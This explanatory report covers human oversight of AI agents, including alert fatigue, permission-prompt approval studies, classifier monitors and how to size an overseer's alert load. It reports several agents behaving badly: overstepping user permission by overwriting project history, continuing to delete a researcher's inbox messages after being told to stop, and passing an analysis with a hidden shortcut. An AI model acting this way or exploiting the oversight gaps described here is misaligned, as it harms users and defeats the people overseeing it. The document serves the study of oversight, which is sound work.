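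### Recall of public health messages

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, measured how memory for a work message changes with the number of other messages. They randomly assigned 528 doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and vets in King County, Washington, to receive public health messages by email, fax or text, or none at all. They sent a message about a real event every quarter. Five to ten days after each message, interviewers phoned participants to ask whether they had received a public health message and what it was about.

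If someone named a different topic, the interviewer asked whether they remembered a fake topic, and then whether they remembered the real one. Anyone who claimed to remember the fake topic got no credit for remembering the real one. This was a sensible precaution, since 28.1% of those who said they remembered the real topic after prompting also said they remembered the fake one.

The researchers then counted how many other messages the health department had sent each person through its email lists in the weeks around the study message. Each extra message per week was associated with 41.2% lower odds of recalling the study message (odds ratio 0.588, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.87). They detected no difference in this association between professions, between men and women, or between email, fax and text.

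A 41.2% fall in the odds of remembering means a smaller percentage fall in recall. The odds are the chance of remembering divided by the chance of forgetting, so 50% recall means odds of 1. From there, one extra message a week lowers the odds to 0.588, which is 37% recall. Two lower them to 0.346, or 26% recall, and three to 0.203, or 17%. The estimate is imprecise. At the ends of the interval, one extra message would lower recall from 50% to 28% or to 47%.

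Even these steps extrapolate beyond most of the data, because two or three extra messages a week is already more than most participants received. Only 24% of them subscribed to any of the email lists. Subscribers received an average of 0.33 to 1.13 messages a week, depending on the study message, and the average for all participants was 0.21. With ten extra messages a week, the formula gives a recall of 0.5%. For someone who sees 1,000 alerts in a five-day week, it gives practically zero, yet the security analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed could still describe individual alarms from very busy queues.

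The formula assumes that every extra message multiplies the odds by the same amount, and nobody has tested that beyond about one message a week. If the square-root curve is more accurate, each extra message does less harm than the one before. The health workers could also leave the department's emails unopened, while the overseer has to answer each alert she opens.

The health workers' message rates weren't assigned at random, because people chose whether to subscribe. The analysis also covered only people who remembered receiving some public health message, which could distort the comparison. Suppose that in each group, 40 of every 100 people remember the study message. Another 30 subscribers, but only 6 non-subscribers, remember a different message instead. The rest remember no message and are excluded. Measured recall would then be 57% for subscribers (40 of 70) and 87% for non-subscribers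 (40 of 46), although both groups remembered the study message equally well. Comparing recall among everyone interviewed would avoid this distortion.

The result fits what laboratory studies of interference would predict, but it is weak evidence that extra messages cause forgetting. Its slope can't be used to set an alert limit. Baseman and colleagues also couldn't link forgetting a message to failing to act on it. For example, a doctor might forget a warning she has already passed on to her colleagues.

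### Displays that show the earlier steps

An overseer wouldn't need to remember the raw invoice rows if the request to send report.csv showed where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such a display with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

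| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

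The linked display combined the earlier steps into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the restriction, and every fact in it was also in the log.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, reviewers with the linked display approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than those with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). They also decided about five seconds faster.

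Reviewers with more information also rejected more harmless requests, so they approved fewer unsafe ones partly because they were more willing to reject requests in general. But they were also better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled figures gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the short description, 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the linked display.

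The experiment did not test recall, because reviewers with the first two interfaces had never seen the earlier steps and those with the other two had them on the screen. We can't infer from it how much an overseer would remember of steps she saw hours earlier, or how much a link would add to that. The results do suggest that a display can supply facts she would otherwise have to remember.

When the violation depended on a chain through several steps, the linked display did no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. These numbers are too small to settle much, but relating many facts may be hard even when a display gathers them in one place.

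A person or a tool still has to find the earlier steps. The monitor Hossain and colleagues built to find them caught 69 of 80 test violations that depended on earlier events, but 16 without its running record of past events. When the monitor misses a connection, the reviewer sees no link and may conclude that none exists.

### Remembering to act later

Suppose an overseer decides at eleven o'clock that she will ask an engineer about an agent's password when he gets back at two. Unless he reminds her by asking about the alert, she has to remember on her own while she is reading something else. Psychologists call remembering to carry out an intended action later prospective memory. People can fail at it even when they could describe the intention perfectly if asked.

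Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, studied prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, in a monitoring task. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them on to the next sector and watched for possible collisions. They also had to remember to depart from the usual action when accepting certain aircraft and do a different one instead. An overseer is in a similar position when she has approved much the same request all morning and must remember to refuse the next one from a particular agent.

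Participants whose display listed the aircraft and the special actions did no better than participants with no aid. When the display flashed as one of those aircraft needed accepting, people forgot the special action less often and did better at accepting other aircraft and spotting conflicts. The improvement in the other tasks suggests that keeping an intention in mind takes attention away from the rest of the work.

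Interruptions make people more likely to forget what they meant to do, as happened to the clinicians whose notifications vanished when they opened them. In *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, Westbrook, Coiera and colleagues (2010) watched 40 doctors in an Australian emergency department for 210 hours. The doctors were interrupted 6.6 times an hour and did not return to 18.5% of the interrupted tasks. The share they forgot was probably smaller, because some tasks may have become unnecessary or passed to a colleague, and doctors may have finished others after the observer had left.

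If the overseer had to postpone half of her actions and never carried out 18.5% of those, she would complete 91% of what she decided to do. If she had to postpone all of them, she would complete about 82%. These losses are much smaller than those from unread and misjudged alerts, but each one wastes an alert she had already found and judged correctly.

The number of postponed actions depends less on the 4 actionable alerts than on how many others she can't settle immediately. If 1 in 10 of the 120 alerts she reads needs an answer from somebody else, she collects 12 open questions a day. Long-term memory can store an intention for days, so she doesn't have to keep all 12 in working memory, but something has to remind her of each one at the right moment. New alerts that pop up while she is reading make it harder to remember them, and alerts that wait silently in a queue avoid at least that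 interruption.

### Written lists and other records

Instead of relying on memory, the clinicians whom Hysong and colleagues interviewed kept paper reminders, because their software couldn't remind them to check whether a patient had completed a follow-up test. Some also left their notes on a patient unsigned so that the software would alert them to the unsigned note. Once they had processed an alert, its contents were hard to retrieve.

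A paper list works only if the person looks at it in time. The unsigned note is clumsy, but it reappears without her having to remember it, much like the flashing display in the air traffic experiment. It also adds an alert to a queue that clinicians already found too long.

People tend to remember less of what they have recorded. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people recalled which folder held a statement better than they recalled the statement itself. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*, Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the lower recall of saved information only when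 people had reason to trust the saving process.

This forgetting can be useful. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) found that people learned a new list of words better if they had first saved the previous list and could rely on the saved copy. An overseer who saves an unresolved alert may find it easier to concentrate on the next one, although these experiments used word lists and trivia and did not involve decisions that other people were waiting for.

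She may not know when to look at the record. If she has filed this morning's alert and forgotten which password it mentioned, seeing the same password in an afternoon alert won't remind her of it, so she will have no reason to use a search tool. Software can compare passwords, files and agents across alerts and show her the earlier alert beside the new one when they match. When she postpones an action, she can record both what to do and which event should trigger a reminder, so that the question about the agent's password reappears when the engineer logs in at two.

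## Whether the limits hold when people review AI agents' actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who watched dials, read mammograms, prescribed drugs or ran chemical plants. In 2026, several researchers measured how people review AI agents' actions. Their studies mostly concern approval requests, and none followed a full-time overseer through a queue of 200 alerts, but they are the closest evidence on whether such an overseer would miss as much as the older research predicts.

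### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic published the largest study in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, where they approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

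Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with its auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that checks each action) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Chance could have moved the testers' rate by about two percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the gap.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. At the 5% rate, the overseer in the running example would catch one of the 20 actionable alerts she receives in a five-day week.

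Long exposure can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts already approved 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had kept up that early rate, the overall miss rate would have been 83% instead of 86.4%, so a cap on session length would have prevented few misses. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% resembles the vigilance decrement, but it has several possible causes. By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester has learned that dangerous ones are rare, has got used to clicking, and may be tired. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

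By Anthropic's counts, putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If the two had erred independently, the combined share would have reached 90.5%.

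### How far the result carries

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven such commands or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. Using a short trial to select overseers would work only in the second case.

Testers also had little reason to worry about a miss, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting a database in a throwaway environment harms nobody. Each refusal, however, could slow down the task they were there to do, so it was fairly sensible to demand a lot of evidence before refusing. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful, but they may have assumed that the evaluation was about the code.

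Many of the testers probably didn't read the prompt. Anthropic reports that ordinary users of Claude Code, its coding agent, refuse 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, catching 13.6% of the dangerous ones implies a sensitivity of about 0.8. A careful reader with the running example's sensitivity of 2, who refused harmless requests at the same rate, would have caught 55%. Inattention is a more plausible explanation for this gap than testers studying a clearly dangerous command and seeing nothing wrong with it.

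Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, which is a reason to look for other evidence on the classifier. The comparison favours the classifier if the test commands were mostly the destructive kind it targets. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

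*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post by Anthropic's engineers, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so this doesn't contradict the later 11%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do stop some dangerous actions.

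In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The testers mostly lacked that advantage because they were working on someone else's project. According to the post, auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

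Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though this evidence is weaker than the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often, with all the extra flags for trivial matters, serious harm would have been equally common in both modes.

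Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people who review a few changes to a system they are responsible for do far better than the testers did. They may well do better, but the study didn't test that.

### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. Fatigue may explain part of the difference, since a plan covers many commands and so comes up less often, but plans and commands also differ in other ways.

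A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another method, and the agent then writes a new one. The 39% is therefore not evidence that people would catch a dangerous plan, and comparing it with the testers' 13.6% would be a mistake.

People can also understand a plan more easily, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission request usually shows a command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and judged that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough (a few reports involved both). One of their examples is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.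 Another is an ordinary build command that sets off a malicious script in third-party code, which then reads the user's private login key.

A fully alert reviewer might approve both. Public reports can't provide a rate, because people don't report the prompts they handled well. But the reports do suggest that some approvals that look careless in a log were the best decisions reviewers could make from the text on the screen.

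Timing could also matter, because a plan arrives before the work begins, when the user is thinking about the task, while a permission request often interrupts other work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. They also care about whether they can undo an action. Someone who approves an easily reversed command without reading it may have decided, perhaps correctly, that it isn't worth reading.

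Many people stop some or all of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. That rate was 93% in the earlier post, so the share refused has more than halved. Users may have become less careful, agents may have become better, or the mix of commands that still trigger a prompt may have changed.

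### Fewer prompts and more approvals

If people approve actions without checking them because they see too many prompts, showing fewer prompts should make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for permission, with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, the day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

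One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, an AI model let 8 of the required actions through and sent the participant the remaining 10 actions, including all 7 excessive ones. The last group began by writing standing rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask, or could never do it.

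| | Asked about every action | AI filter | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules saw 39% fewer prompts than those who answered every one, but approved a far larger share of the excessive actions they saw. Few of their rules decided anything in advance, because they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the assistant carried out.

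Yan rightly calls the comparison of approval rates exploratory. The first two groups answered prompts about all seven excessive actions, whereas people with standing rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading her messages would have chosen "never", so her refusal would not count towards the approval rate, which raises the rate for that group. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group towards the end, so people were not assigned to it entirely at random.

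Neither problem accounts for the whole difference. The share of excessive actions carried out includes those that a rule blocked or allowed automatically. After adjustment, this share was still 20 percentage points higher among people with standing rules than among people who answered every prompt (95% interval 8 to 32). Among participants recruited before the late addition, the gap was 25 points, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

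People who wrote rules for the assistant still approved 24 of 56 excessive actions that they had said beforehand it should never take. The reason is unclear, but they may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did.

The comparison between the first two groups is more reliable because Yan assigned people to them at random. The filter removed most of the harmless prompts, so excessive actions rose from 39% of what people saw to 70%. People also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. They should have missed fewer excessive actions if misses fall as prevalence rises, but they approved slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance.

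The people behind the filter may have had a harder job, because it had removed the most obviously harmless actions. They refused 11% of the harmless actions they saw, compared with 6% in the group that saw everything. Applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled figures gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the filter and 1.8 without it. These are rough estimates from very few actions, but sensitivity would be expected to drop if the job were harder.

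The experiment shows that a design can cut the number of prompts by almost 40% and still let excessive actions through more often. An organisation that reports only how many prompts it has eliminated would count such a design as a success. However, nobody in the experiment was overloaded and the session took only about 11 minutes, so it doesn't show how people would cope with 200 alerts a day.

Many people would welcome some of the actions counted as "excessive." For example, all 31 people with standing rules who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight let the assistant do it. Without that call, approval was still 32% among people who answered every prompt and 61% among people with standing rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made everyone more relaxed.

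### Reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied real work over a longer period. They used public records of pull requests that AI agents had written and submitted to well-known projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone reviews before it is added. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months.

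These reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

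Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality over time. All four main agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

The researchers found that later changes were no smaller than earlier ones, so size doesn't explain why reviewers approved them more readily. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and the human programmers hadn't. More persuasively, approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. If updates to the agents were the cause, approval should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. Even so, reviewers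 may have learned with experience to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would have improved the code they received.

The fall in comments does not necessarily mean that reviewers inspected the code less. Yu and colleagues interpret it that way because reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers write comments largely to point out problems, so someone who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, however carefully she reads.

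Response times don't show whether the limits hold either. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting time, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

Counting the faults in changes that the same people approved early and late would decide between the two explanations. Without that count, the study shows that approval rises with experience, but not whether oversight got worse. Even the final approval rate of 42.4% is far below the 97% for single commands, though the two aren't directly comparable because a code reviewer can leave a comment without approving or rejecting anything. Still, people who set aside time to review something legible don't approve almost everything.

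### Stepping in instead of approving

Some people think that approval rates are the wrong thing to worry about, because skilled users oversee an agent in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the work that the agent does before it next stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

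The figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which interprets them as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

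People who no longer have to answer hundreds of harmless prompts can spend their attention where they expect trouble. They can often undo a mistake even if they catch it late, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. The agent can also help by asking when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

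None of these figures measures harm prevented, though. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but Anthropic didn't count those separately.

A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer attention. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so she seldom has to interrupt it. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users still let over 90% of turns run without interruption. People who use the product for 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten.

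Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, object that a pause button helps only someone who can tell when to press it. To intervene in time, they argue, a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. At a computational biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. A supervisor waiting for something to look wrong would have had no reason to step in. The team discovered the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps.

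Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its occasional failures are harder to notice. If they are right, experienced users' relaxed habits will become riskier as agents improve, even if the agents fail less often.

The overseer doesn't have time to read everything that agents write. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, ten times as long as the overseer has for an alert.

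The same laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker way to check one analysis. He plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate in moving forward and back. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check can still miss errors, such as one that shifts every label by one video frame and leaves the plot looking plausible. But selective intervention is much more promising when a supervisor has a sign like this to look for than when she has only a scrolling log.

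Human review is least promising when harm is quick and permanent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, among cases where the report made the timing clear. But some or all of the damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell.

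### How the older predictions stand

Comparing the studies suggests that people reviewing AI agents' actions also approve a larger share of unsafe ones when these are rare. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe, and volunteers approved between 24% and 55% of those, depending on the display. Yan's participants who answered every prompt saw excessive actions 39% of the time and approved 40% of them. When a dangerous command came only once in a session, Anthropic's testers approved it 86% of the time. This pattern roughly fits the low-prevalence effect, but Anthropic's testers were also busy with a coding project, while participants in the other two studies only had to review.

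In the table, "supported" means that a study of AI review found the predicted effect, even if its cause is uncertain.

| Prediction | Verdict for AI review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: people miss a larger share of harmful actions when these are rarer | Untested | The comparison between studies fits, but no study varied rarity alone at the low rates that overseers face |
| False alarms: people catch more when fewer harmless requests surround the harmful ones | Contradicted, weakly | Yan's filter cut harmless prompts from 11 to 3 without reducing approvals of excessive actions, though a session of minutes is too short for distrust to build up |
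| Rate: people miss more when alerts arrive faster than they can read them | Untested | None of these studies varied how fast requests arrived |
| Session length: people catch less as a session goes on | Supported | Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early and about 5% after 50 prompts, which could be fatigue, habituation or learning that danger is rare |
| Memory: people miss more when a decision depends on something they saw earlier | Untested | Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did better when the screen listed earlier steps, but none of them had to remember those steps |

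## Choosing how many alerts to send to one overseer

The studies of people reviewing AI agents don't give a safe number of alerts a day, but an organisation can estimate one from its own figures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate how many events a day need action, how long an alert takes to read, and how bad each kind of error is.
2. For several settings of the monitor's threshold, count the alerts it would send and the actionable ones among them.
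3. Calculate how many of those the overseer would catch.
4. Choose the setting with the best balance of catches and needless actions.
5. Decide what happens to the actions that the monitor no longer sends her.

### The estimates

In the running example, 5 of the agents' 100,000 daily actions need stopping. A real organisation would struggle to estimate that number precisely. A count of known incidents omits any that nobody noticed, and at a rate of 1 in 20,000, someone who checked 1,000 random actions would probably find none. A range such as 3 to 10 a day reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the calculation is quick enough to repeat for both ends.

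The number also depends on who decides what "needs stopping" means. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, leaving 30% that needed a person's attention, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe, leaving 64%. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than these simulated ones did. The organisation should write down its definition of "needs stopping" before counting the actions that meet it.

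The average reading time is more useful than the median, because a few alerts that take 20 minutes each can use up a large part of the day.

The penalty for each kind of error is a matter of judgement. Turan assigned 50 points to automatically allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 to allowing one that needed approval, and 1 to asking the reviewer about a safe one. With a reviewer who never made mistakes, these penalties favoured sending her almost every action. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed this result, so several ratios are worth trying.

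### How many events she would catch

An engineer can find out what each threshold would flag by running the monitor over old logs that contain known harmful actions. The logs need a fair number of these actions to give a precise estimate. If a threshold flags 70 out of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%.

Suppose the monitor flags 4 of the day's 5 harmful actions when it sends 200 alerts, 3.5 on average when it sends 60, and 2 when it sends only the 20 most suspicious. The overseer has a sensitivity of 2, spends three minutes on each alert and has six hours to review them. These numbers are all invented. She shifts her criterion half as far as would be ideal if misses and false alarms mattered equally, and she never forgets to act.

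At 60 alerts a day, 3.5 are actionable, a prevalence of 5.8%, and 56.5 are harmless. That is about 16 harmless alerts for each actionable one, and the natural logarithm of 16 is about 2.8. With half the ideal shift, the criterion formula gives 1 + 2.8/4, or 1.7. At that criterion, she acts on 62% of the actionable alerts she reads. She has time to read all 60, so she catches 3.5 × 0.62, or about 2.2 a day.

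When she receives 200 alerts, 4 are actionable. She reads 60% of the alerts and acts on 51% of the actionable ones she reads, so she catches about 1.2 (4 × 0.6 × 0.51). When she receives 20, she reads them all and acts on 67% of the 2 actionable ones, so she catches about 1.3. The table also includes 120 alerts, the most she can read. The figure of 3.7 actionable alerts at that setting is an estimate based on the settings on either side.

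| Alerts sent per day | Actionable alerts among them | Share she reads | Share she acts on, of the actionable alerts she reads | Caught per day | Needless actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 60% | 51% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 120 | 3.7 | 100% | 55% | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 100% | 62% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A middle load is best even though this overseer never tires. At 20 alerts, the monitor sends her only 2 of the 5 harmful actions. At 200, it sends her 4, but she leaves 1.6 of them unread and misjudges 1.2. She catches fewer at 200 than at 60 mostly because she runs out of time, since she would catch 2.0 if she could read all 200. The small remaining difference comes from the lower share of harmful actions among the 200 alerts.

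The overseer catches almost as many problems at 120 alerts as at 60, so the exact number matters little within that range. The lower end is still better, because reading alerts all day leaves no time for breaks, and the queue grows whenever several arrive together.

The choice also depends on how bad a needless action is compared with a miss. If they are equally bad, an overseer with 60 alerts does slightly more harm than good, because she stops 2.2 harmful actions and needlessly interferes with 2.5 harmless ones. In that case, only the setting with 20 alerts does more good than harm. If a miss is between about 3 and 100 times as bad as a needless action, 60 is the best of the four settings, even allowing for the looser criterion she would then use. If a miss is worse than that, 120 is slightly better.

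The estimate for 60 alerts may be too high, because a stricter threshold probably leaves her with cases that are harder to judge. If her sensitivity fell from 2 to 1.5, she would catch 1.5 a day instead of 2.2. Her sensitivity would have to fall to about 1.3 before 60 alerts did no better than 200. A drop of 0.5 is plausible, since sensitivity fell by roughly that much with the AI filter in Yan's experiment.

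An error in the reading time could matter as much. If she needed only two minutes per alert, she would read 180 of the 200 and catch 1.8, so cutting the load to 60 would help much less.

### What happens to the rest

Cutting the load from 200 alerts a day to 60 removes 140 a day, including one actionable alert every two days on average. Only 1 in 280 of the removed alerts is actionable, compared with 1 in 50 (2%) of all alerts. At three minutes per alert, finding one more actionable alert would take 14 hours of reading.

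The organisation can let those 140 actions run and log them, block them, or hold them until someone has time to review them. It could choose differently for different types of action. Someone should still read a few at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if they included far more than one harmful action every two days.

Reading 60 alerts takes the overseer three hours and leaves her three more, so she could read each alert for six minutes instead of three. If sensitivity grows with the square root of reading time, she would then catch 2.9 a day. That estimate is optimistic for short logs, but the extra three hours would probably do more good on these 60 alerts than on the 140.

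### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan reached a similar conclusion by a different route, with a simulated reviewer who becomes less reliable as the work piles up. A monitor gave each of the 125 actions a risk score. It allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to the reviewer, whose chance of stopping a dangerous action was

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

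A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. By the 45th, she stops 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th on, she stops 20%. Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that the monitor allowed or the reviewer approved.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when she receives everything |
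|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse than the best setting at all three capacities. But the best setting still sent 80 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 10. An exhausted reviewer still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, so even in this model it would be a mistake to stop sending alerts once she reaches her capacity.

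Under Turan's formula, adding a harmless action to the queue can lower the number of dangerous actions the overseer stops, because it makes her less reliable on the dangerous ones that come later. Adding a dangerous action never lowers that number, so if a monitor could tell the two kinds apart perfectly, there would be no reason to withhold any dangerous action from her.

The result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan acknowledges not having measured on people. The 0.02 and 0.2 in the formula are also assumptions, and a reviewer who tired more slowly could do best when sent every alert.

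Other parts of the model also differ greatly from ordinary oversight. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, compared with 2% of the alerts in the running example. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It also never refuses a harmless action and never recovers during a session. The simulation is useful for showing that more review can reduce safety, but its percentages can't be used to set a limit.

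### Adjusting the load during the day

Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most such software assumes that the person is equally accurate all day, but *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then falling. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, climbs to 100% and then sinks towards 70%. In this model, the person tires only from the cases she handles and starts each session fresh.

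Zhang and colleagues' software learns whether to hand over a case based on the case itself and how many the overseer has already judged, while keeping her total between an upper and a lower limit. It might give her a hard image early in the session but classify an equally hard one itself near the end. Zhang and colleagues report that it was more accurate than earlier methods when the same share of cases went to the expert, even with experts whose fatigue followed patterns that were not in its training data. Those experts were also simulated, so the comparison shows how much the method helps if people tire in roughly this way.

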